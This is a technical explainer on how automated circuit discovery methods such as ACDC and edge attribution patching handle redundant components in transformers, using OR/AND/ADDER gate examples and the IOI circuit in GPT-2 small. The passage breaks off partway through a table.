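# How automated circuit discovery algorithms prune redundant components

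## What is a circuit, and when are two of its components redundant?

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned by examining its internal parts. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. An algorithm then searches the network for a small set of connections, called a circuit, that can produce the behaviour alone, and discards the rest.

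Most of these algorithms measure or estimate how much would change if a connection were removed, and discard the connection if almost nothing would. This works well when each part does a job that no other part does. But trained networks often contain several parts that do the same job, and removing any one of them changes little because the others still do it. This test therefore can't distinguish a part that has a backup from a part that has no function. Depending on the algorithm, the circuit may include one of the copies or none.

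### The model as a graph

These networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. Every head and MLP reads the residual stream and adds its output back into it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

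Since the outputs add up, a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, usually heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that takes in its output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,923 edges. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. It is tiny by present standards but still the usual test subject. Newer models have more components, though not vastly more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts between 234 and 1,188 in the models it studies, all of which have four billion parameters or fewer.

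A circuit is a subset of the edges (or, in coarser work, of the nodes). A graph with 32,923 edges has 2 to the power 32,923 possible circuits, which is too many to try, so every practical method takes some shortcut.

### Removing a part by patching

The crudest way to remove a component from a trained network is zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components have learned to rely on the average value of what they receive, and zero may be far from that average. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts.

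Patching is more targeted and needs two matched prompts. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang and colleagues introduced, the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle to" with "John". Running the model on this prompt gives the clean run. The corrupted run uses a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a bottle to", which has the same grammar but no obvious answer. To patch a component, a researcher saves its value while running the model on one prompt, substitutes that value while running the model on the other, and observes how the output changes. Patching an edge replaces only what one particular receiver gets from one particular sender.

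The choice of corrupted prompt matters because patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A head that recognises English sentences does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect, even if the model can't do the task without it.

Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests differ in more than direction, and redundancy is one of the main reasons.

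"How the output moves" needs a number. One common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one (here "John" minus "Mary"). The other is the KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution p of the full model with the distribution q of the altered one:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that only two tokens exist, and the full model gives John a probability of 0.9 and Mary 0.1. If a patch makes both 0.5, the logit difference falls from ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to 0, and the KL divergence is about 0.37. If a patch makes the model *more* confident, with 0.99 for John and 0.01 for Mary, the logit difference rises to about 4.6, which looks like an improvement, but the KL divergence is about 0.14, which shows that the output has changed.

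This asymmetry causes trouble in practice. When Conmy and colleagues had an early version of their search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), maximise the logit difference, the value swung between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run, compared with about 3.55 for the full model. They came to regard KL divergence as the least flawed metric they had tried, although it also counts changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

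### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A component usually receives many inputs, and the effect of removing one depends on how the component combines them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the possibilities into three gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. An OR gate needs any one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums their separate contributions.

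All three are easy to build from ReLU, a function common in MLPs. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x be 1 when the first input has its clean value and 0 when it has its corrupted value, and define y the same way for the second input.

| x | y | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | AND: ReLU(x + y − 1) | ADDER: x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
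| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Noising starts from the bottom row, where both inputs are 1. Corrupting either input of the OR gate alone leaves the output at 1, but corrupting both drops it to 0. Each input therefore has zero effect when tested alone, even though the two together account for the gate's whole output. Corrupting either input of the AND gate removes its whole output, and corrupting either input of the ADDER removes half.

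Denoising starts from the top row, and the results for OR and AND are reversed. Restoring either OR input changes the output to 1, whereas restoring a single AND input leaves the output unchanged. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising finds all the parts of an AND and denoising finds all the parts of an OR. Both methods find the parts of an ADDER.

Real components don't fit these gates so neatly, but the gates do seem to reflect real differences between edges. Chen and colleagues sorted the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task into the three types, then removed either one or two edges into the same receiver. Removing two AND edges raised the KL divergence about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges raised it much more than removing one. Removing a single OR edge hardly raised it at all. The OR result is weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues had labelled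 an edge "OR" when denoising found it and noising didn't, so a small effect from a single removal is partly built into the label. The AND and ADDER results are harder to explain this way.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a candidate circuit, and later work mostly uses them or variants of them. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is performance on the task, which for IOI is the average logit difference. F(C) is the performance that remains after knocking out every component outside C.

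A circuit C is faithful to the model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. On IOI, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and it ranks the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only about 80% accuracy for the same model on IOI, probably because other words can beat both names. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has an average logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, so it reaches 87% of full performance.

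If the OR gate is the entire model, with M = {x, y}, then the circuit C = {x} outputs 1, as the model does. The circuit is therefore perfectly faithful, even though it omits y, which is half the mechanism.

Completeness exists to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit, remove K from the circuit and also from the full model, and compare. The incompleteness score is

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

and it should be small for every K. In the OR example, choose K = {x}. The circuit without x is empty and outputs 0. The model without x still has y and outputs 1. The score is 1, as bad as it can be. If K is empty, the score is just the faithfulness gap, so, as Niels and Iván note in a LessWrong post on these criteria, a circuit can't be complete without being faithful.

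Checking every subset is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, even before anyone splits the heads by token position. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample. Random subsets gave small scores, and so did removing whole classes of heads. But a greedy search that picked heads one by one to make the score worse found subsets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The best-known circuit in the field therefore fails its own strictest test, even though people built it by hand with redundancy in mind.

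Some later papers use a test that needs less computation: they remove the circuit from the model and check that the model can no longer do the task. Chen and colleagues do this, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that accuracy after ablation was 0.0% for 69 of its 75 circuits. However, a circuit that lacks a redundant copy can still pass this test if both copies depend on the same upstream component. For example, if a component s feeds both x and y, which then feed an OR gate, the circuit {s, x} passes. Removing it leaves y, but y no longer gets useful input from s, so the behaviour disappears. The original score detects the missing copy with K = {x}, because the circuit then outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1 through s and y.

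Minimality is about the opposite fault, having too much. It asks that every component v in the circuit matter in at least some situation. Formally, there should be a subset K of the rest of the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Why bring in K at all? Because of redundancy, again. In the OR circuit {x, y}, removing x alone changes nothing, so a simpler definition would call x superfluous, and y too. Set K = {y} first, and removing x takes the output from 1 to 0. Both inputs pass. By this standard duplicates belong in the circuit, which is the opposite of what one gets by keeping only the parts whose individual removal does damage.

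The definition is flawed because it considers only one component at a time. Niels and Iván give the example of a component A that does the task perfectly, alongside two others that always output +1 and −1 and so cancel. Removing either of those two ruins the sum, so both count as necessary, even though removing them together changes nothing.

### Duplicates, backups and many weak components

"Redundant" covers at least three different arrangements, and the algorithms don't treat them alike.

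Duplicate components all write their signals during the clean run, so the receiver gets more than it needs, as in an OR gate with both inputs on. Conmy and colleagues built this case as a miniature transformer, with two heads that each output 1 and an MLP that computes their OR, to test how circuit discovery handles it.

A backup is a component that contributes little until another one fails. Niels and Iván model this with a component B₁ that inhibits a second component B₂, so that B₂ contributes only once B₁ is gone. One way to write such a pair is x + ReLU(y − x), where x and y are 1 if B₁ and B₂ respectively are intact and 0 if not. In all four cases, the result matches the OR column of the table. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR gates, though they note that real backups usually replace only part of what was lost.

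Denoising exposes duplicates, but it fails on a fully dormant backup. It copies a component's clean-run value into the corrupted run, and B₂'s clean-run value is zero because B₁ is suppressing it, so denoising B₂ restores nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that scoring components individually on the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

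The completeness criterion requires a circuit to include backups, though Niels and Iván think one could argue for or against including them. A backup is silent when the model runs normally, so it doesn't belong in a circuit meant to describe what the model normally computes. But without the backup, the circuit would wrongly predict what the model does after someone deletes a head.

The remaining arrangement has no pair of copies. Suppose ten components each contribute 0.2, and the receiver computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is their sum. With all ten, s is 2.0, but the output can't rise above 1. Removing up to five components doesn't change the output, because s is still at least 1.0. Removing a sixth lowers the output to 0.8. This is called saturation, which means that above a certain point, small changes in the input don't change the output. No single component is necessary, and none is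 sufficient, since restoring one alone yields only 0.2. Any five produce the full output, so there are 252 equally good smallest circuits.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did IOI well after they knocked out any single MLP other than the first. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first together, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model now favoured the wrong name. So the later MLPs matter jointly but hardly at all individually. We can't tell from this experiment whether the cause is saturation, backups or many small losses adding up. Knocking out eleven MLPs at once may also push the network into a state so unlike normal operation that we learn little about how it usually works.

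### The IOI circuit

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found is the standard real example because it contains so much redundancy. It consists of 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, grouped into seven classes. Together they carry out a procedure a person could follow: find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. In the John and Mary example, "Mary" appears twice, so the answer is "John".

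Thirteen of the heads, in four classes, rule out the repeated name. Two Previous Token Heads, four Induction Heads and three Duplicate Token Heads detect that the name has occurred before, and four S-Inhibition Heads steer later heads away from it.

 

The other thirteen heads write the answer and matter most for redundancy. The three Name Mover Heads attend to the earlier names and copy the remaining one to the output. The eight Backup Name Mover Heads normally do little of this but take over when the Name Movers are removed, which is how Wang and colleagues discovered them. The two Negative Name Mover Heads push the output away from the correct name and lower the model's confidence, possibly to limit the loss when the model is wrong.

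These classes correspond only partly to the gates. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates on this task draw their inputs almost entirely from heads of a single class, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head, as one would expect of duplicates. But they found that the three Name Movers feed an ADDER, so these heads share a job without being fully interchangeable. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. They think redundancy is more likely when one looks at only a narrow range of the model's behavior. IOI is a very narrow range, so two heads that can replace each other there may do quite different things on other text.

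## Why does ACDC keep only one of two duplicates?

ACDC finds a circuit by starting with the whole model, testing the edges one at a time, and permanently deleting any edge whose removal barely changes the output. Conmy and colleagues wrote it to automate the work of patching connections one by one from the output backwards, which researchers had been doing by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses ACDC because, in models above 160 million parameters, its circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, a faster gradient-based method, kept only 2–15%.

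Because of how ACDC tests edges, it always deletes one of two exact duplicate edges and keeps the other unless the threshold is very high.

### The algorithm

ACDC takes the full graph G, a set of clean prompts, a matched corrupted prompt for each, and a positive threshold τ (tau). It maintains a current graph H, which shrinks during the search. To run H, ACDC runs the model on a clean prompt but gives every edge missing from H its value from the corrupted run. KL(G‖H) is the KL divergence between the full model's output and H's output, averaged over the prompts.

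1. Set H equal to G, so that KL(G‖H) is zero.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node v in this order, and go through the components w that feed it.
4. For each w, remove the edge from w to v temporarily, and call the resulting graph H_new.
5. If KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ, replace H with H_new, so that the edge is gone for good. Otherwise, put the edge back.
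6. After the last node, return H as the circuit.

Step 5 compares H_new with the current H, so it measures only the change in KL divergence caused by removing that one edge. ACDC also removes an edge if doing so lowers the KL divergence, because the difference is then negative.

The user controls the size of the circuit through τ. On the IOI task, a τ of 0.00398 left 443 of the 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small. ACDC never reconsiders a decision, so it needs only one test per edge. On a coarser graph of the same model, one IOI run took Conmy and colleagues eight minutes on a single A100 GPU, though runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

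### Tracing the OR gate

Suppose the OR gate from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), determines the model's probabilities for two tokens, John and Mary. When the gate outputs 1, John has a probability of 0.9 and Mary 0.1. When it outputs 0, each has a probability of 0.5. Losing the gate therefore produces a KL divergence of about 0.37, as in the earlier example. Let τ be 0.05.

| Edge tested | Gate inputs still in H | Effect of removing the edge | Rise in KL | Decision |
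|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate → output | x and y | output no longer receives the gate's signal | 0.37 | keep |
| x → gate | x and y | gate still outputs 1, because of y | 0 | delete |
| y → gate | y only | gate outputs 0 | 0.37 | keep |

When both edges were in place, the edge from y had no more effect than the edge from x. It became necessary only because ACDC had already deleted the edge from x. ACDC keeps one copy because it makes each deletion before running the next test. An algorithm that tested every edge on the intact model, then deleted all the apparently useless ones together, would remove both inputs and lose the behaviour.

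If the copies are exact, a smaller positive τ will not keep x as well, because removing x raises the KL divergence by 0, which is less than any positive τ. Setting τ to exactly 0 would keep x, but it would also keep every edge that has no effect because it is unrelated to the task.

Real copies are rarely exact, so a low τ sometimes keeps both. But KL divergence rises slowly for small changes. In the two-token example, these are the costs when the removal of one imperfect copy lowers John's probability from 0.9:

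| New probability of John | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 0.85 | 0.011 |
| 0.80 | 0.037 |
| 0.77 | 0.057 |

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with thresholds that included 0.00398 and 0.0575. If the full model gives the right name, John, a probability of 90%, then at the lower threshold ACDC would keep a copy whose removal reduces that probability to 85% and delete one whose removal reduces it to 88%. At the higher threshold, it would delete a copy even if removing it reduced the probability to 80%. ACDC therefore treats a fairly wide range of partial substitutes as duplicates.

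Deleting the edge from x to the gate can lead ACDC to delete earlier edges too. Later in the search, ACDC reaches x and tests the edges that feed it. If only the gate used x's output, nothing inside x can now affect the result, so removing these edges changes nothing and ACDC deletes them as well. The deletions continue backwards until they reach a component that also feeds something else in the circuit, which can erase a whole pathway. In a real transformer, a head usually feeds many later components, so it may stay in the circuit through another edge. The circuit then includes the right component but is missing one of its connections.

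The circuit might also lead a researcher to conclude that the model needs y, the copy that ACDC kept. Removing y destroys the behaviour in the circuit {y}, but not in the full model, which still has x.

Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on small one-layer transformers that implement each of the three gates. ACDC found both inputs of the AND gate and both inputs of the ADDER, whose heads contributed 1 and 1.5. It found only one input of the OR gate, and the search order determined which. When they ran ACDC in the denoising direction, the problem occurred at the AND gate instead. Restoring one AND input changes nothing, so ACDC excludes that input from the circuit but leaves it at its clean value. When ACDC restores the other input, both are clean and the output jumps, so it keeps only the second input.

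Testing edges individually can also make a circuit too large. ACDC keeps both cancelling components in Niels and Iván's example because it never tests removing them together.

### The order of testing picks the survivor

When components are exact duplicates, ACDC keeps the one it tests last. The graph's structure partly fixes the order, because ACDC must process a node before the nodes that feed into it. But it can test the components that feed a single node in any order. Conmy and colleagues test later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first.

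With this order, if a head in layer 6 and a head in layer 9 have the same effect on the output, ACDC tests the layer 9 head first, deletes its edge, and keeps the layer 6 head. If heads 2 and 7 of the same layer are duplicates, ACDC keeps head 2. Head numbers are arbitrary, so swapping the weights of heads 2 and 7 doesn't change the function the model computes, but ACDC then keeps the other set of weights.

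ACDC also uses the same order at every receiver, so when two duplicates feed several receivers, it removes the same one each time. Someone who compared many ACDC circuits might therefore overestimate how much early layers contribute.

Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results, the induction task, where a model continues a repeated sequence. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it should predict "ley". They used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, which has 305 edges in their graph. They found that going through the heads in *increasing* order, from 0 to 7 within each layer, was important for getting better circuits. They don't explain why, but redundancy is a plausible reason, because the model has two induction heads, numbers 5 and 6 of the second layer. These can't be exact duplicates, though, because both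 appear in the example circuits that ACDC found with a τ of 0.5623.

This exception seems to have caused some confusion about the default order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes increasing head number as ACDC's standard order, while Conmy and colleagues' main description gives decreasing order. Reproducing a particular circuit therefore requires knowing which order the code used. The order also matters outside toy models. Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer and got substantially different IOI circuits at the same threshold.

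Order can matter even without duplicates. Conmy and colleagues also tried a version of ACDC that deletes an edge unless doing so moves the circuit's logit difference much further from the full model's, and found that it depended even more on the order. Suppose, for example, that ACDC has already deleted some heads that push against the right answer on IOI, so that H has a logit difference of 4.5, compared with the full model's 3.55. It then tests a useful head that adds 0.9. Removing this head brings H down to 3.6, closer to the full model, so ACDC deletes it. If ACDC had tested the head earlier, when H was still at 3.55, removing it would have opened a gap of 0.9, and ACDC would have kept it. This can also happen to some extent with KL divergence, since it too rises when a circuit becomes more confident than the model.

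### The OR gate experiment

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an appendix, using their miniature transformer with two heads that feed an OR gate. It has one layer, and its residual stream holds a single number per token. The dataset is one prompt, and they remove a component by setting its output to zero. The correct circuit has three edges, one from each head to the MLP and one from the MLP to the output.

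The experiments compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) scores each component using a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the component's value changes slightly, and keeps the highest-scoring components. Subnetwork Probing (SP) gives each component an adjustable mask that blends its clean value with a corrupted value or zero. It trains the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while using few components, then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

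| Method | Heads found | Anything extra |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one of two | nothing |
| HISP | neither | the input node |
| SP | one of two | the input node and inputs to one of the heads |

ACDC removed one head for the reason already explained. HISP removed both because the MLP receives an input of 2 but needs only 1 to output 1. A slight change in either head therefore leaves the MLP's output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. SP needs one head to match the model's output, and keeping the other would only increase the penalty for size. HISP and SP include the input node by default, which accounts for some of the extra parts. Conmy and colleagues say they are unsure why SP also kept the key and value inputs of one head, two of the signals an attention head receives.

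This experiment shows what the three methods do with perfect copies. Conmy and colleagues built the redundancy in by hand, so we can't use the results to estimate how often language models contain copies close enough for the same thing to happen.

The ACDC paper responds to this result by saying that "many easy fixes exist" and that future work should prioritize explaining real language models, where it is less clear which improvements to the algorithms would help most. It supports this by citing later work that estimated the effects of edges from gradients. That method was very effective on real models, although it was no better at finding OR gates.

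It's reasonable to care more about real models than about a toy with two heads, but real models have redundancy too, which weakens the reply. The IOI circuit, one of the real circuits used to test ACDC, has a great deal of it. The ACDC paper also doesn't say what the easy fixes are. The most obvious one is to test edges in pairs, which would expose both inputs of a two-input OR gate. But GPT-2 small has about 542 million pairs of edges, and testing pairs would still miss a gate with three interchangeable inputs. Chen and colleagues list this kind of fix among the possible remedies, along with changing the search order so that different edges survive, but they warn that testing combinations soon becomes computationally intractable.

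### Many heads and small losses

When there are more than two copies, ACDC deletes all the surplus ones. Suppose ten equal heads each add 1 to a sum s, and the receiver outputs the smaller of s and 3, divided by 3. With all ten heads, s is 10 and the output is 1. ACDC deletes the edge from one head, which lowers s to 9 but leaves the output at 1. It can delete seven edges this way without changing the output. With three heads left, another deletion would lower the output to 2/3, so ACDC keeps all three, provided that this drop worsens its metric by at least τ.

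ACDC keeps one of 120 possible sets of three heads, and the testing order alone determines which one. The resulting circuit matches the model's output perfectly, but it makes each of its heads look necessary, even though removing any seven of the ten heads from the full model would have no effect.

In that example ACDC stopped in time, because the cost of a deletion jumped from nothing to something substantial. When losses build up gradually, the threshold may never stop it. Take a different set of ten heads, again invented for illustration, whose contributions simply add up. None is a copy of another that could cover its loss. Suppose that removing k of them raises the KL divergence to 0.01k². The k-th deletion then adds

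0.01k² − 0.01(k − 1)² = 0.01(2k − 1)

Let τ be 0.2.

| Deletion | KL before | Cost of this deletion | KL after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2nd | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5th | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 9th | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 10th | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Each deletion adds less than 0.2 to the loss, so ACDC deletes all ten heads. The total loss is 1.0, five times the threshold. With a τ of 0.1, ACDC would delete five heads, for a total loss of 0.25, and keep the other five because deleting any one of them would add 0.11.

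The squared shape is a reasonable simplification for small losses because KL divergence has its minimum where the circuit matches the model, and a smooth curve is almost flat near its minimum. Similarly, in the earlier two-token example, lowering John's probability by 0.05 raises KL divergence by 0.011, and lowering it by 0.10 raises the divergence by 0.037, more than three times as much. The deletions that ACDC makes first therefore tend to look least harmful.

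τ limits the increase in KL divergence from each deletion, not the total. If ACDC deletes n edges, it guarantees only that the final KL divergence is below nτ. For the IOI run that kept 443 edges at a τ of 0.00398, this bound is about 129, which is too high to be useful because a divergence of 0.37 was enough to turn a confident answer into a coin flip. Most deletions add almost nothing to the divergence, so actual totals are far lower, but they can still be many times τ. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a four-layer transformer that fills in argument names in Python docstrings, the text that documents a function. With a τ of 0.005, ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 edges and the circuit's KL divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. With a τ of 0.095, it kept 34 edges and the divergence was 1.2, about 13 times the threshold.

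Checking the whole circuit at every step can prevent this build-up. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a greedy algorithm that deletes a component only if the remaining circuit still meets a fixed standard of faithfulness. With a limit of 0.2 on total KL divergence, the algorithm deletes four of the ten additive heads, which brings the divergence to 0.16, and keeps the other six because a fifth deletion would raise it to 0.25. It also goes through the circuit repeatedly until it can delete nothing more, whereas ACDC makes a single pass. The later passes remove components that were useful when first tested but have since become useless, for instance because the algorithm has deleted everything that fed them.

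On the OR gate, however, this algorithm does the same as ACDC. The circuit {y} reproduces the model's output exactly, so it meets any standard of faithfulness, and further passes can't restore x because they only delete components.

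## Why do gradient scores rate saturated duplicates near zero?

ACDC keeps one of two duplicates because it deletes the other before testing again. This is slow, since every test needs another run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids these runs by estimating the effect of every edge from one gradient, computed while the whole model is intact. Because both duplicates are still present at that point, changing either one alone barely affects the output, so EAP scores both near zero and drops both.

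Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned this estimate into a circuit discovery algorithm in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They built on attribution patching, a shortcut Neel Nanda had proposed for estimating many patching effects at once.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Let L be the metric, for example the logit difference, and let e be the value that an edge carries. Noising the edge replaces its clean value with its corrupted value, which changes the metric by L(e_corr) − L(e_clean). Finding this change exactly requires running the model again with the patch in place. But a smooth curve looks almost straight over a short distance, so the slope at the clean value gives an estimate:

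L(e_corr) − L(e_clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e, with the gradient at e = e_clean

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and the right-hand side is the EAP score. Suppose an edge carries 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and the metric rises by 0.4 for each unit the edge carries. The score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, so corrupting the edge should lower the metric by about 0.8. Real edges carry vectors, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

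Forward passes on the corrupted and clean prompts give every corrupted and clean value. A backward pass, as in training, then gives the gradient at every component's input. The graph has many more edges than components, but all the edges into a component share one gradient, because the component's input is the sum of what they carry and a small increase on any one of them raises that sum by the same amount. The score of the edge from u to v is the change in u's output times the gradient at v's input, so scoring every edge takes only arithmetic on stored numbers.

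For GPT-2 small, EAP's three passes take the place of more than 32,000 separate patching runs.

EAP takes the absolute value of each score, averages it over the prompt pairs, and keeps the k edges with the highest averages. The absolute value matters because some edges push the model away from the right answer. Syed and colleagues found that on IOI, edges from the Name Mover Heads had mostly negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference, while edges from the Negative Name Mover Heads had mostly positive scores. Without the absolute value, EAP would rank one of these groups last.

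### The OR and AND gates at the clean point

The OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). In the clean run, x and y are both 1, so the expression inside the ReLU is −1. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so the gradient is zero for both x and y. Each input's score is therefore (0 − 1) × 0 = 0.

The AND gate computes ReLU(x + y − 1). When both inputs are 1, the expression inside the ReLU is 1 and the ReLU's slope is 1, so each input scores (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, or 1 in absolute value.

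| Gate | Gradient for each input | Absolute score of each input | Sum of scores | Effect of corrupting both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The scores add up to the true joint effect only for the ADDER. For the AND gate, their sum includes the same loss twice. This does little harm because both inputs belong in the circuit and both rank high. For the OR gate, the scores add up to zero even though removing both inputs causes a loss.

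EAP still gives a score of 1 to the edge from the OR gate to the output, so the resulting circuit contains the gate but neither of its inputs. A large enough k would restore both inputs, but in a language model they would score the same as thousands of irrelevant edges. HISP, which also ranks components by a gradient, dropped both heads of the toy OR gate for the same reason.

The zero scores also spread backwards. By the chain rule, the gradient at x's input is the gradient at the gate times the derivative of x's output with respect to that input. If x feeds only the gate, this product is zero, so every edge into x scores zero too. EAP therefore loses both duplicates' pathways, whereas ACDC can lose one.

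Gates without inputs do occur in practice. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ran EAP on subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP selected many heads with no incoming edges, and pruning these heads left nothing of the circuits that had started with 100 or 200 edges. Hanna et al. attribute this to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, rather than to duplicates. That edge is essential on this task, and the other methods they tried, unlike EAP, scored it highly.

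### A bad approximation and a bad question

On the OR gate, corrupting x alone changes nothing, so the gradient of zero exactly matches the effect of the patch it is meant to approximate. People often explain EAP's failures by saying that the gradient is misleading when a component is saturated, which is true in some cases but not this one.

Linearisation error, the gap between the gradient's estimate and the real effect of patching one edge, is easy to confuse with one-at-a-time error, which comes from testing an edge while all the others stay intact. One-at-a-time error remains even when each edge's effect is measured exactly.

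A receiver that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its inputs, can show either error or both. In every row below, s exceeds 1 in the clean run, so the gradient is zero. Every edge has a corrupted value of 0.

| Inputs in the clean run | EAP score of each edge | Exact effect of corrupting one edge | Effect of corrupting all edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| one edge that carries 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
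| two edges that carry 0.8 each | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| two edges that carry 1 each | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EAP misses the single edge, which has no duplicate, only because of linearisation error, so a better approximation would recover it fully. With two edges of 1 each, there is no linearisation error, and a perfect estimate would still be 0. With two edges of 0.8 each, a perfect estimate would raise each score from 0 to 0.2, which might not be enough to include them in the circuit.

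Attention gives a realistic example of the single saturated edge. A head turns its raw attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which is nearly flat once one weight is close to 1. Suppose a patch lowers one token's raw score advantage over its only rival from 6 to 0. The token's weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.015, about 34 times too small.

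In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many such misses in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, particularly among the queries and keys from which a head computes its attention scores. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fix removes a linearisation error inside each head, but it doesn't help when either of two heads can compensate for a change in the other, because the exact effect of patching either one is also small.

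The flat region may also lie further downstream than the next function. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the linearisation error as a sum of a curvature term and a remainder:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the component's value and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. They found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Their correction adds the curvature term to the estimate. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this lowered the average error for the five most important heads from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects, and repeating the correction in five smaller steps lowered it to 3%.

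This correction wouldn't raise a duplicate's score. The smooth function x + y − xy matches the OR gate in all four rows of its truth table. Its slope in x is 1 − y, which is 0 in the clean run. That slope doesn't depend on x, so the curvature term for x alone is also 0, and so is the corrected score. The information about the duplicates is in the cross term, which describes how changing y alters the slope in x. When both inputs are corrupted, this term is (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1, which equals the change in the gate's output.

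Zhang and Wang leave out the cross terms because the number of computations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components. They correctly note that this doesn't affect the ranking of individual components, but a perfect ranking of individual effects would put exact duplicates at the bottom. They also say that better estimates alone don't establish whether a circuit is complete or minimal. For the original ReLU gate, even the cross term would be zero, because the gate is flat in every direction around the clean point.

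In one comparison, Hanna and colleagues removed linearisation error by scoring every edge with exact patching and then selecting a circuit from those scores. They warn that scoring each edge independently may still be less accurate than ACDC. This is certainly true for an OR gate, where selecting edges by their exact scores drops both inputs.

### Starting from the corrupted run

To estimate denoising instead, EAP multiplies the gradient in the corrupted run by the change from the corrupted value to the clean one. With x and y both 0, the expression inside the OR gate's ReLU is 1, so the slope is 1 and both inputs score 1. The expression inside the AND gate's ReLU is −1, so the slope is 0 and both its inputs score 0.

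| Gate | Score of each input, clean point | Score of each input, corrupted point | True joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
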